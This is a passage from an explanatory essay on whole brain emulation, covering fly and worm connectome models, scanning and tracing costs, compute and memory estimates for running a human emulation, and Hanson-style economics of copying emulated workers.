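Shiu's model had no body, so Eon made a useful addition by connecting it to a virtual one in a closed loop. The surroundings stimulate the brain, the brain moves the body, and the movement changes what the fly senses. But nobody has scanned the muscles and joints of the fly whose brain was mapped, so the engineers had to devise a way to turn neuron firing into forces on the legs. Троицкий вариант points out that nearly all the freedom to adjust the system lies in this step. FlyWire also covers only the brain, not the nerve cord, which corresponds to our spinal cord and contains the neurons that drive the legs. When the virtual fly walks convincingly, it is therefore hard to know how much of that is due to the mapped wiring.

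Less than three weeks after the video, Bingni Brunton's group at the University of Washington showed that a convincing walk proves little. They connected the *worm's* connectome to a virtual fly's body through a small network trained to reproduce how real flies walk. The creature, which they called a digital sphinx, walked with six coordinated legs and realistic joint movements, even though a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than the worm has neurons in total. The worm's wiring only supplied activity complex enough for the trained network to use.

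The sphinx shows that a video of natural movement can't distinguish a meaningful simulation from a meaningless one. Eon's fly may still be more meaningful than the sphinx, because its feeding circuit comes from a model that had passed tests in living flies, and nothing comparable supports the sphinx. A better test would be to use the virtual fly to predict how silencing a neuron changes behaviour, then silence the same neuron in real flies and check the prediction under conditions that nobody used for tuning.

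Outsiders could not easily run such a test. When Eon made the announcement, it had published the brain model's code but not the code connecting it to the body. By mid-October 2026, there was still no peer-reviewed paper. The 95% accuracy figure that circulated with the video comes from Eon's announcements and does not appear in Shiu's paper.

The wiring data have since improved. In September 2026 the journal *Cell* published a fully checked connectome of a male fly's nervous system, with 166,700 neurons. It includes the nerve cord, so modellers could trace the brain's signals much closer to the legs, though they would still have to work out what the muscles do.

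### Fish, mice and people

Larval zebrafish may soon provide a better test of whether anyone can copy a particular animal. They have about 100,000 neurons and are transparent, so researchers can record activity across most of the brain. One team recorded over 70,000 neurons in a single fish for about two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light, then imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. Once the neurons in those images have been traced, modellers can build a network from the fish's wiring and compare the network's activity with the recordings. The recordings have only about one frame a second, so they miss individual spikes.

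A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. The largest piece densely mapped so far is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Modellers therefore have to invent most of the wiring. The Blue Brain Project, for example, modelled 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex by placing computer-generated cells at realistic densities, connecting them wherever their branches came close together, and removing connections until the number of synapses looked right. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, built a model of a column of mouse visual cortex with about 230,000 neurons and adjusted it to match recordings. Researchers have also simulated a mouse's cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. All of these models represent a typical rodent's cortex rather than that of a particular animal.

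Better microscopes may not make it possible to record activity throughout a mouse brain. Researchers can now record about a million mouse neurons at once, but brain tissue scatters light, so they can't reach neurons deeper than about 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that anyone emulating a mouse will have to predict what most neurons do from their structure and chemistry. They hope to learn how to make these predictions in fish and flies, where researchers can check them.

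Simulations of the human brain have advanced further in size than in accuracy. Max Schons, who led the work on the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describes the largest attempt in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. A team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a person has, for about five minutes of biological time. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain. The scan was far too coarse to show individual cells, and each simulated neuron had only a fifth to a tenth of the synapses it should have. The work showed that a supercomputer can run a network of that size, but it did not emulate any particular person's brain.

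The Stanford Digital Brain Project, which Stanford announced in November 2026, goes further in that direction. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), it will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. The scanners will measure blood flow and magnetic fields. Blood flow responds over about ten seconds, and even an unusually sharp scan averages it over hundreds or thousands of neurons. Such a model might usefully predict how a brain will respond to a picture or a story. But the scans don't show individual neurons or synapses for it to copy, so on the definitions used here it would be a simulation even if it worked well.

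### Scanning a whole brain

Mapping the wiring of a particular mouse or human brain requires imaging it at a resolution of roughly 10 to 25 nanometres, fine enough to follow the thinnest branches of neurons and see their synapses. Nearly all existing connectomes come from electron microscopes, which scan slices a few tens of nanometres thick. The images show the shapes of cells clearly but almost nothing of their chemistry, so two synapses with different receptor proteins can look the same but behave quite differently.

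In expansion microscopy, researchers infuse brain tissue with a gel that swells and enlarges it, so they can image it with ordinary light instead of a sharper microscope. They can also attach coloured antibodies to particular proteins, so the same scan can show both wiring and some chemistry.

One team expanded a piece of mouse cortex about sixteenfold and imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours, finely enough to trace its wiring. At that speed, a single microscope would need about 330 years for a mouse brain and about 900,000 years for a human one. Another expansion system collects data about 56 times faster, but too coarsely for tracing. A microscope with the second system's speed and the first's resolution would need about 16,000 years to image a human brain. The faster system costs $175,000 to $250,000, so 16,000 microscopes at that price would cost $3–4 billion and could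 finish in a year. That estimate leaves out staff, storage and repeated rounds of staining, but it suggests that imaging a human brain looks like a large industrial project.

Tracing has been a much bigger problem than imaging. In the largest human sample, a cubic millimetre of cortex removed during epilepsy surgery, experts needed more than 3.5 hours to correct each neuron after software had traced it. At that rate, correcting all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours.

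Estimates of the cost and time needed to map a mouse brain have fallen quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging the brain would cost $200–300 million, correcting the tracing would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole job would take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks it could take about five years and $100 million. He bases this on expansion microscopy, on protein "barcodes" that make neurons easier to follow by giving them distinct colours, and on PATHFINDER, Google's AI tool for tracing neurons.

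Nobody has shown that these methods work together at anything like that scale. The barcode demonstration covered about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, and a mouse brain is around 45,000 times larger. Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic microns an hour, so a mouse brain would take nearly seven million hours. The cost will depend heavily on whether those are hours of human work or machine time.

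The cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from about $16,500 for the worm to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects, and Zanichelli and colleagues project about $1 by 2030. Even at that price, a human connectome would cost $86 billion. Per-neuron costs from small brains also somewhat understate the cost for larger ones, which have more tissue to image per neuron. A mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly brain but 10,000 times the volume.

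### What a scan leaves out

Suppose that somebody had a perfect scan. It would show the synapses as they were when the brain died, but the emulation also needs to know how to change them. Sandberg and Bostrom's rule for a brain's next state covers both its electrical activity and its synapses, and here it helps to write these separately:

activity(t+1) = f(activity(t), synapses(t), inputs(t))

synapses(t+1) = h(synapses(t), activity(t), chemistry(t))

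Neuroscientists have studied for decades how neurons respond to signals, so they understand f reasonably well. The update rules, h, cover changes that last for seconds, changes in synaptic strength that build up over minutes or hours, and the growth and loss of whole synapses over days or weeks. The slower changes are less well understood because they depend on gene activity, the making of new proteins, hormones and sleep.

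In a frozen emulation, the synapses never change, so it can hold new information only in its neural activity. That activity soon fades, so the emulation could behave plausibly for no more than minutes.

Working out h from scans is difficult because it describes a change, and measuring a change requires at least two observations of the same synapse. Electron and expansion microscopy both require dead tissue and use it up. A team could scan one mouse before training and another after it, but the two mice would have had different synapses even before the training. Microscopes that work in living animals can image the same neurons repeatedly over months, but they resolve details of about half a micrometre at best, and only near the surface. That resolution is enough to follow a branch of a neuron but far too coarse to show the molecular state of its synapses.

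Researchers could instead grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them in known ways, and destroy different batches at different times to see what has changed. By one rough estimate from 2026, a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many they would need, or whether neurons in a dish learn as they would in a head. Simulating synapses molecule by molecule would avoid the need to grow neurons, but for now it costs thousands of times more per measurement. Simple mathematical learning rules already fit particular laboratory experiments quite well, but it is unknown whether they also fit the messier activity of a brain in everyday life.

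Small errors in the update rules, h, could matter a good deal. Benzodiazepines impair memory, antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and lack of sleep disrupts learning, all by changing the brain's chemistry while leaving most of its wiring intact. An emulation with slightly wrong update rules might therefore seem fine at first but gradually become a different person.

The missing rules also make scanning riskier. If researchers don't know which proteins matter for learning, they don't know which ones to stain, and a team that leaves one out can't go back to the same brain.

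### Who would pay for part of a brain?

Unfinished emulations are useful to science, although the sceptics' first premise was that they do no useful work and so attract little money. Fly researchers already use the connectome to decide which neurons to study, and Shiu's model helped another group find the circuits that make a walking fly stop. Schons compares emulations to scientific instruments. A researcher could repeat an experiment on the same virtual brain any number of times, changing one thing at a time. The Allen Institute expects a working digital brain to help test drugs and study diseases such as Alzheimer's and ALS.

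Drug testing is the application of partial emulations most likely to bring in large sums, but it may come rather late because today's models are badly suited to it. Many psychiatric drugs act on serotonin, dopamine or their receptors, whose effects the fly model reduces to simple excitation. To predict what an antidepressant does, a model would need the chemistry that current scans mostly miss. It would probably also need the update rules, since the drug takes weeks to work.

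Cost and commercial demand are also mismatched across species. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that an emulation project would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars for an animal with under a million neurons, $1 billion or more for a mouse, and more than $10 billion for a human. But they concede that flies and zebrafish have little medical or industrial use. The mouse is the first of these animals whose emulation drug companies might want, so somebody has to spend well over $1 billion before there is much to sell.

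Until then the money has to come from governments, donors and patient investors, and there isn't much of it. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Eon raised $3.5 million in its first substantial funding round. A $33 million project led by Harvard to map part of a mouse's hippocampus seems to have been affected by changes to American research funding in 2025, although the work continues. Stanford's project has rich donors, but they are paying for the kind of brain model that doesn't need a map of the brain's wiring.

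Inexpensive partial results could still keep the field going. Neuroscientists use the same microscopes and tracing software that emulation needs, and they will want a mouse connectome whether or not anyone plans to emulate a mouse. Sandberg and Bostrom expected roughly this, and it has worked for brain maps. But there is no sign yet of a profitable emulation product that would pay for work on the next, larger brain.

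### Dates

The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of the zebrafish and the fruit fly in three to eight years, and of a human in a few decades. Schons gives much the same forecast for humans in his essay for Asimov Press, where he says he doesn't expect an emulation within a few years but finds it plausible that his readers will live to see one. The two forecasts are not independent, because the Allen Institute was reporting on work that Schons led and one of its own researchers co-wrote.

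Secondary sources also credit Anders Sandberg with a median date of about 2064. They cite different papers for it, so his assumptions are hard to check, and the date deserves less weight than its precision suggests. It is consistent with "a few decades".

Eon is much more optimistic and said in March 2026 that it would emulate a mouse within two years. Schons thinks mapping a mouse's wiring would take about five years, even with the newest methods and enough money. Eon could meet its deadline only by mapping the wiring much faster than that or by using a model whose wiring is mostly guessed.

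Slow progress on the worm is a reason to expect emulations to arrive later than even the more careful forecasts. The worm's connectome has been available since 1986, and it has fewer neurons than a fly uses to move its legs, yet no emulation of it can learn. Recording methods have improved greatly since then, so the fly needn't take forty years. But the date also depends on what people agree to call an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum criteria don't require learning, so a human model could meet them many years before anyone could build one that remembers the previous day.

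## What would an emulation cost to run, and how fast could it think?

On today's chips, a human brain emulation would probably cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour to run and think at roughly the speed of a person. Both figures depend on how much biological detail the emulation needs, which nobody knows. Zanichelli and colleagues calculated how much arithmetic a whole brain would take using a moderately detailed model of each neuron and synapse.

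### Counting the arithmetic

The usual measure of computing speed is FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second), where an operation is a calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The model neuron has five compartments, so that signals can behave differently in the cell body and its branches, and each compartment tracks the ion channels that produce spikes. The model synapse has resources that run down with use and then recover. The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps per second of brain time. Each step takes 345 operations per neuron and 8 per synapse.

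| | Number | FLOP/s each | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | 3.45 million | 3.0 × 10^17 |
| Synapses | 170 trillion | 80,000 | 1.36 × 10^19 |
| Whole brain | | | about 1.4 × 10^19 |

Synapses account for 98% of the computation. Simulating a neuron takes about 43 times as much computation as simulating a synapse, but there are nearly 2,000 synapses for every neuron.

The estimate of computing per neuron looks reasonable. It uses 690 operations per compartment per millisecond, and models of this type usually need between a few hundred and well over a thousand. The number of synapses is less certain, since estimates for the whole brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The most precise measurement puts 164 trillion in the neocortex, give or take 17%, which leaves very few of the total assumed here for the rest of the brain. That may be about right, because the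 cerebellum has most of the brain's neurons but perhaps not many of its synapses (one large simulation gave it 5.4 trillion). If the true total is 1,000 trillion, the synapses will need about six times the computing and memory estimated here.

This model also leaves out long-term learning. The person who made the one-day estimate thinks adding it would roughly double the arithmetic, to 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. That figure is part of his longer calculation of what an emulation would cost to run. An AI model wrote most of the appendices behind the calculation. The main inputs match those of Zanichelli and colleagues, but some of the later steps contain mistakes.

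His unit of hardware is Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI companies have bought in large numbers. An H100 can do about 1,000 trillion operations a second with circuits that specialise in multiplying large, dense tables of numbers. AI models rely on those circuits, but a brain simulation can't use them because its connections are sparse and irregular. It has to use the chip's ordinary circuits, which do 67 trillion operations a second. Zanichelli and colleagues compare their total with the 10^20 FLOP/s of xAI's Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Colossus appears to have seven times the power an emulation needs, but its ordinary circuits provide only about half of what is needed.

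### Waiting for spikes

Most of this arithmetic is wasted, because neurons in the human cortex and hippocampus typically average only 0.5 to 4 spikes a second. If a neuron fires once a second, there is no spike to process in 9,999 out of every 10,000 updates to its synapses.

An "event-driven" simulation leaves each synapse alone until a spike reaches it, and then calculates what has happened to the synapse in the meantime. This works because the synapse's variables drift back towards their resting values along a known curve:

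x(t + Δt) = x_rest + (x(t) − x_rest) × e^(−Δt/τ)

Here Δt is the time since the last spike and τ sets how quickly the variable recovers. One calculation per spike replaces thousands of small steps. It takes about 100 operations, compared with 8 for each small step, but at one spike a second the synapse needs only 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000. The total for all synapses falls 800-fold, to 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

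The neurons still need updating at every step because their voltages never stop changing. These updates were only 2% of the original arithmetic but are about 95% of what remains. The total is now about 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 44 times less than before. Zanichelli and colleagues put the saving at several orders of magnitude even for this detailed model, but on these inputs it can't exceed a factor of 47, even if the synapses needed no arithmetic at all. Real programs would save less, because they also have to track the spikes and send them between chips. The 2026 calculation assumes a saving of 10 to 50 times.

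### Why memory sets the price

If every synapse needed updating at every step, reading data from memory would be an even bigger problem than arithmetic. At 16 bytes per synapse, the simulation would have to read 27 billion gigabytes a second. An H100 can read about 3,000 gigabytes a second, so this would take nine million of them. Event-driven simulation removes nearly all of this traffic, but idle synapses still take up memory because a spike could arrive at any moment.

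At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). That agrees with the one to three petabytes that Zanichelli and colleagues give on their website. Allowing the emulation to learn roughly doubles the storage, since each synapse then needs a record of its recent activity. Storing some of the numbers less precisely brings the total down to about 3.5 petabytes, or 4.5 if the learning variables need full precision. The only other large reduction in the calculation comes from "pruning", which means deleting the weakest 50 to 90% of synapses in the hope that the emulation still works without them.

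An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory and rents for about $2 an hour, so the costs come to:

| | Memory | H100s | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning, learning variables at full precision | 4.5 petabytes | 56,000 | $113,000 |
| No pruning | 3.5 petabytes | 44,000 | $88,000 |
| Moderate pruning | 2 petabytes | 25,000 | $50,000 |
| Heavy pruning | 1 petabyte | 12,500 | $25,000 |

The published figures for the last three rows are rounded down slightly too far, to 40,000, 20,000 and 10,000 chips, with a central cost of $40,000 an hour. The appendix's estimate of 5,000 chips for the arithmetic also seems to count one saving twice, and should be about 9,000. Neither mistake matters much, because memory requires more than 9,000 chips anyway. Pruning matters more, because nobody has tested it on a brain model of this kind and the price roughly doubles without it.

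The American supercomputer El Capitan could, in theory, already hold such an emulation. It has over 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and can perform 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Machines of that class cost around $600 million. So people aren't prevented from emulating a person today by a shortage of hardware.

### Five times real time, at best

An emulation's speed depends on how quickly it can finish each 0.1-millisecond step of simulated time. In the 2026 design, every chip has to finish its share of a step and exchange spikes with the others before any of them can begin the next. They have 100 microseconds to do this in real time, and 20 at five times real time. With 20,000 chips, each one simulates 4.3 million neurons, and the arithmetic for those neurons takes about 11 microseconds. At five times real time, that leaves 9 microseconds for everything else. At ten times real time, the whole step would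 have to finish in 10 microseconds, which is less than the neuron arithmetic alone takes. The author concludes that an emulation could run at up to about five times human speed.

That is probably too optimistic for this design. If neurons fire once a second, the emulation has to read and rewrite each synapse's data about once a second. With 2 petabytes of data, that makes 4 petabytes of traffic per second in real time and 20 at five times real time. In theory 20,000 H100s can move 60 petabytes a second, but the author expects them to achieve only 10 to 30% of that, or 6 to 18 petabytes a second, for scattered reads and writes like these. The top speed is then between 1.5 and 4.5 times real time, or a third of that if neurons average three spikes a second.

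An emulation that costs $40,000 an hour to run at one to five times real time would cost $8,000 to $40,000 per hour of human-equivalent thought. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so the emulation would cost 40 to 200 times as much as hiring the person it was copied from.

The largest simulations so far are much slower than this, while the fastest are very small:

| Simulation | Neurons | Hardware | Speed |
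|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of cortex (2023) | about 100,000 | 35 programmable chips | 20 times faster than real time |
| Patch of cortex (2023) | about 100,000 | 1 graphics chip | 3.7 times faster |
| Human-sized brain (Fudan University) | 86 billion | 14,012 graphics chips | 65 to 119 times slower |
| Human-sized cerebellum (2021) | 68 billion | 82,944 supercomputer nodes | 578 times slower |

The patch of cortex has become a standard test. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, report that the time needed to simulate one second of its activity fell from several minutes in 2014 to a twentieth of a second in 2023. But the test is much easier than emulating part of a real brain, because it uses very simple neurons and doesn't require the synapses to learn. Its wiring is also random within certain rules, so a program can regenerate connections as it needs them instead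 of storing them. The system that held the speed record in 2022 regenerated its connections this way and ran four times faster than real time. An emulation could not do this, because it has to preserve the details of a particular person's wiring.

### Could Hanson's speeds be possible?

Hanson expects typical emulations to run about a thousand times faster than people. Each step of the simulation would then have to finish in a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels only 30 metres. A message takes about ten times as long to cross a data-centre network and come back.

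The cost per hour of thought needn't rise with speed, since an emulation that uses a thousand times as much hardware to think a thousand times faster also does a thousand times as much thinking. But on the same assumptions about memory traffic, a single emulation running at that speed would need 4 to 13 million H100s, even if they could all communicate instantly. A forecast made for the scenario *AI 2027* puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026.

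So Hanson's speeds are out of reach on this design, but other designs are possible, and simpler neurons would help a lot. The simplest common spiking model takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, compared with 3,450 for the five-compartment neuron, and would cut the 11 microseconds of arithmetic to about a tenth of a microsecond or less. The appendix dismisses this kind of saving because neurons are only 2% of the work in the original count, but they are most of it after the switch to event-driven simulation.

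Purpose-built chips could reduce the memory traffic by keeping each synapse's data next to the circuits that use it. The fastest cortex simulation used 35 chips made with a 28-nanometre process, which is several generations old. Senk and colleagues find that, for ordinary processors and graphics chips, speed on this test has roughly quadrupled each time the process's nominal feature size has halved. If special-purpose hardware followed the same trend down to 5 nanometres, it would be about 30 times faster and run the patch of cortex at around 600 times real time. That extrapolation is very generous, because smaller transistors don't make messages between chips travel any faster. The patch also has only 100,000 neurons. At the same number of neurons per chip, a human brain would need about 30 million chips.

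Communication delays between chips may be tolerable, because signals in a real brain take several milliseconds to travel between distant regions. Chips that simulate distant regions could therefore exchange spikes every few dozen steps instead of after every one. At a thousand times human speed, several milliseconds of brain time become several microseconds, which is long enough for a signal to cross a network. Neighbouring neurons communicate faster than that, so they would have to be simulated on the same chip or adjacent ones.

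Hanson could therefore still be right about speed if very simple neurons are good enough and somebody pays to develop the chips. Existing neuromorphic machines suggest that this would be a big project. Intel's Hala Point, one of the largest, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take 75 of them to provide enough neurons for a human brain and more than 1,300 to provide enough synapses.

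### The same chips running AI

The 20,000 H100s needed to run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips per copy. If future models need 100 chips each, the same chips could run only 200 copies. These numbers probably understate the AI's advantage, since one copy usually serves many users at once.

The gap looks even wider for a single task. A 2,000-word memo takes about 3,000 tokens, or word fragments, which a language model can write for 3 to 9 cents at $10 to $30 per million tokens. An emulation that spent four hours on the memo in real time would cost $160,000, at least 1.8 million times as much.

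This comparison is unfair in several ways. A human professional would charge $800 for those four hours, about 9,000 to 27,000 times the price of the tokens, so most of the gap is between language models and people in general. Companies still pay people to write memos. The price of the tokens in the final text doesn't cover the work of finding out what the memo should say or checking that it is right. The ratio also doesn't apply to jobs that AI can't yet do.

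The choice of hardware also favours AI, because the H100's fastest circuits sit idle during a brain simulation. A chip with less arithmetic capacity and more memory would suit an emulation much better. Chips will presumably also be cheaper by the time anyone has a human emulation to run. But cheaper chips would reduce the cost of AI too, so they would do more to help emulations compete with human workers than with AI.

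Even allowing for all this, a fairer comparison probably would not eliminate a difference of several hundredfold or more. An emulation that needs 20,000 chips can compete only for work where the customer specifically wants a human mind.

### What does faithful copying add?

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap estimates that a human emulation would need between 10^15 and 10^30 FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail. The figures above are near the bottom of that range, so the real cost could be far higher. Some detailed models divide each neuron into hundreds of compartments. With 500 compartments instead of five, the neurons alone would take 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Even with event-driven synapses, that would require about 230,000 H100s and cost $460,000 an hour.

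The best-known lower estimate answers a different question. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how much computing would be enough to do the tasks a brain does, whether or not the program resembled a brain. He considered four approaches:

- Model the brain's parts, but only closely enough to preserve its performance.
- Find a part whose job computers can already do, such as some of the work of the retina, and scale up to the whole brain.
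- Calculate the most computation that the brain's energy supply could support, given the physical limits on efficient computing.
- Infer the brain's computing power from how much information its parts can send each other.

He gave most weight to the estimate from modelling the brain's parts, which was 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. These are one person's judgements after talking to more than thirty experts, and he suspected that the experts he chose tended to favour low numbers. He also stressed that the right software might be very hard to create.

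A single H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP/s if the software can use its specialised circuits. Otherwise it takes eight. That would cost between $2 and $16 an hour, compared with about $40,000 for the emulation. The difference might be seen as the extra cost of copying a brain faithfully instead of just doing its work.

That is only partly right for the arithmetic. Carlsmith's preferred approach also models neurons and synapses, but more simply. If neurons fire once a second, 170 trillion spikes cross synapses every second. At 1 to 100 operations per spike, modeling them takes between 1.7 × 10^14 and 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. An emulation with very simple parts might therefore need little more arithmetic than Carlsmith's central estimate. Much of the gap reflects uncertainty about which details matter, and experiments on flies and fish could narrow it.

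Memory is a better measure of what a faithful emulation would cost to run. Even if each synapse needed only one byte for its strength and four for its destination, a person's wiring would take up 850 terabytes. That would fill the memory of more than 10,000 H100s, at about $21,000 an hour, however simple the simulated neurons were. Pruning or cheaper memory could reduce this cost, but an AI built from scratch doesn't need to store a particular person's synapses at all.

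### Distilling a person

Distillation might avoid most of these costs. AI developers often train a small model to reproduce the behaviour of a larger one, and the owner of an emulation could try the same. The emulation would do many kinds of tasks while a smaller neural network learned to predict its responses.

This would be much easier if the brain divides cleanly into regions. Engineers could record all the spikes entering and leaving one region, train a small network to produce the outgoing spikes from the incoming ones, and replace the region with it before moving on to the next. If the regions are too interconnected for that, the engineers would have only the emulation's words and actions to train on, which contain far less information per hour than the spikes do.

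Gathering the data would be expensive but probably not prohibitive. At $8,000 to $40,000 per hour of thought, a subjective year costs $70 million to $350 million. If the whole process cost $1 billion and saved $8,000 on each later hour of work, it would pay for itself after 125,000 hours, or about a year's work by sixty full-time copies. Time could be a bigger problem. Many copies can generate examples of short tasks in parallel, but recording how one person changes over ten years takes two calendar years, even at five times real time. It may also be seriously wrong to put an emulated person through ten years of life to collect training data.

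It is harder to say how much of the person would survive. A network can probably learn to reproduce the next few seconds of someone's behaviour fairly well. Whether it would form the same memories, change its mind for the same reasons, or have the same personality a year later is much less clear. Memories that never came up during training would be especially easy to lose. If the network learned only from words and actions, it would be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, much like the language model trained on a diary, but with far better data. Replacing the brain region by region would preserve more of its internal structure, but only at the level of whole regions.

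The 2026 calculation doesn't estimate how much distillation could reduce the cost, because its author couldn't find a good way to do so. He doubts that distillation would make emulations competitive. Evolution had to build brains out of slow, wet parts, and much of what brains do has nothing to do with office work, so a network that faithfully imitates a person would inherit a lot of inefficiency. Its owner could remove it by keeping only the abilities that customers pay for, but the result would have to compete with every other AI that can do the same work, without the advantage of being a faithful copy of anyone.

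## How much could be gained by copying and organising unmodified emulations?

The owner of an emulation could get far more work out of it without modifying its brain. They could scan an unusually able person, train one copy and duplicate it, restart copies from a rested state when they tire, and have thousands work together. These methods would give emulations large advantages over ordinary employees, but most of the gains are limited, and AI built from scratch can have nearly all of them too.

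### Choosing whom to scan

How able the chosen person is depends on how many candidates there are and how good the test is. Suppose ability follows a bell curve, on which about two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for how many standard deviations above average the best of n candidates will typically score:

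best of n ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4

No test measures ability perfectly. If scores have a correlation of r with true ability, a person who scores z standard deviations above average will typically be only r × z standard deviations above average in ability, and the rest of their lead is luck. The expected gain from copying the top scorer is therefore r times that person's z.

| Candidates | Best score | Gain if r = 0.8 | Gain if r = 0.5 |
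|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| 10 billion | 6.4 | 5.2 | 3.2 |

*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives the value for ten billion candidates, which is more than everyone alive. The first thousand candidates provide half of the gain available from the whole human race. After that, a better test helps more than a bigger pool. With a thousand candidates, raising the test's correlation from 0.5 to 0.8 adds one standard deviation, while expanding the pool to a million with the weaker test adds only 0.8.

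The top scorer usually won't be the ablest candidate. Even with about 190 candidates, a test needs a correlation of about 0.92 with ability to have a 50% chance of picking the best one. This needn't matter much to an employer, because the top scorer will still be very good.

The pool of candidates may be smaller because few people would agree to be scanned. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain and to use people at the peak of their careers, so candidates would have to give up their bodies. If only one person in a hundred agrees, and willingness is unrelated to ability, a pool of a million becomes ten thousand and the best score falls from 4.9 to 3.9.

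Selection of this kind works only once. After somebody has scanned the most capable willing person alive, there is nobody better to scan, and testing a million copies of her would be pointless because they all start with the same ability. Copying produces no new variation, whereas sexual reproduction produces new combinations of genes, so plant breeders can select again in every generation.

Selection also raises only the average level of ability, not the highest, since the best mathematician alive is probably doing mathematics already. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* gives the example of Google filling a thousand programming vacancies with copies of one very smart, hard-working person. That would be a huge improvement for Google, but no single copy could write a program that the original couldn't have written.

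### Training one worker and paying for many

A copied adult is already educated, which saves two or three decades of upbringing. Sotala cites an American estimate that the first 18 years alone cost $216,000 to $252,000. If a job requires further training, one copy can complete it, and its owner can then duplicate that trained copy.

Hanson's 1994 essay uses the example of an emulated contract lawyer to explain how copying would affect wages. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough for its life to be worth living. She agrees to further copies for the same reason, until the wage for contract law has fallen to the lowest she would accept. A few lawyers who think this way are enough to bring down everyone's wages, and a large share of all contract lawyers will then be copies of her.

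Hanson later gave Gizmodo a formula for the wage in each type of job:

wage = cost of running the hardware + (cost of training ÷ number of trained copies) + whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete

The last term is there because the owner of the only suitable emulation could charge a monopoly price. In Hanson's book, almost all wages fall to within about a factor of four of the hardware cost once a thousand people have been scanned. He also assumes a thousand useful tweaks to their minds by then, so the estimate isn't purely about unmodified emulations. He calls all the copies of one person a "clan" and expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans, whose members would be about as elite as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists.

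With enough copies, the training cost per copy becomes negligible, but each copy still needs its own hardware. At the earlier estimate of $8,000 or more per hour of thought, copies of a brilliant lawyer would be too expensive to replace human lawyers. If each emulation needs 20,000 H100s, the world's AI chips could run only about 2,000 of them. Hanson's economy of copies would require far cheaper computing.

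### Restarting a rested copy

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposed regularly saving an emulation's state and picking the snapshot taken when it was working best. For each short job, the owner loads a fresh copy of that snapshot and deletes the copy when the job is done. Slate Star Codex gives the example of a surgeon who sleeps well one night and then performs every operation as if it were the following morning.

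Shulman thought using short-lived copies might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. Hanson, who calls these copies "spurs", estimates that they would cut costs by a factor of two or three. Avoiding sleep and leisure would save about that much by itself. An emulation that runs all day but works only eight hours uses three hours of hardware time per hour of work. If it works twelve hours, as Hanson expects, it uses two.

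Avoiding fatigue during the day matters less. The book uses an estimate that mental performance falls by 0.1% a minute during work and recovers by 1% a minute during rest, so after an hour's work a person is down by 6% and needs a six-minute break. The gain would be much more than threefold only if the saved moment were far better than the person's ordinary working hours. That may be realistic for writing or mathematics, where people have very good and very bad days. But a copy restored to the same moment of inspiration each time may keep producing much the same idea.

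Short-lived copies could also be useful long before anyone can build an emulation that stays sane for years, which bears on the sceptics' first premise. An emulation with slightly wrong update rules might go mad within a month but work competently for an hour, and its owner could sell that work. Even an hour's work, though, requires the emulation to remember what it did at the start.

The main drawback is that much of what the copies learn is lost. In the comments on a review of his book at the economics site Econlib, Hanson pointed out that workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about their customers, tools and suppliers. For longer projects, Shulman suggests letting a copy study the problem, then taking a new snapshot and using that for the remaining subtasks. This works when the learning comes before the work, but it works badly for a salesman who learns something from every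 customer. If a thousand copies of him each see one customer, they form a thousand separate memories, and nobody knows how to merge those into one brain. The copies can write reports for the one that survives, much as salesmen write reports now.

### A thousand workers, ten times faster

Even perfect workers can't speed up a task that has to happen in sequence. Amdahl's law, which Sotala borrows from computing, gives the limit. If a fraction f of a task can be split among n workers, the task gets faster by a factor of:

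speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

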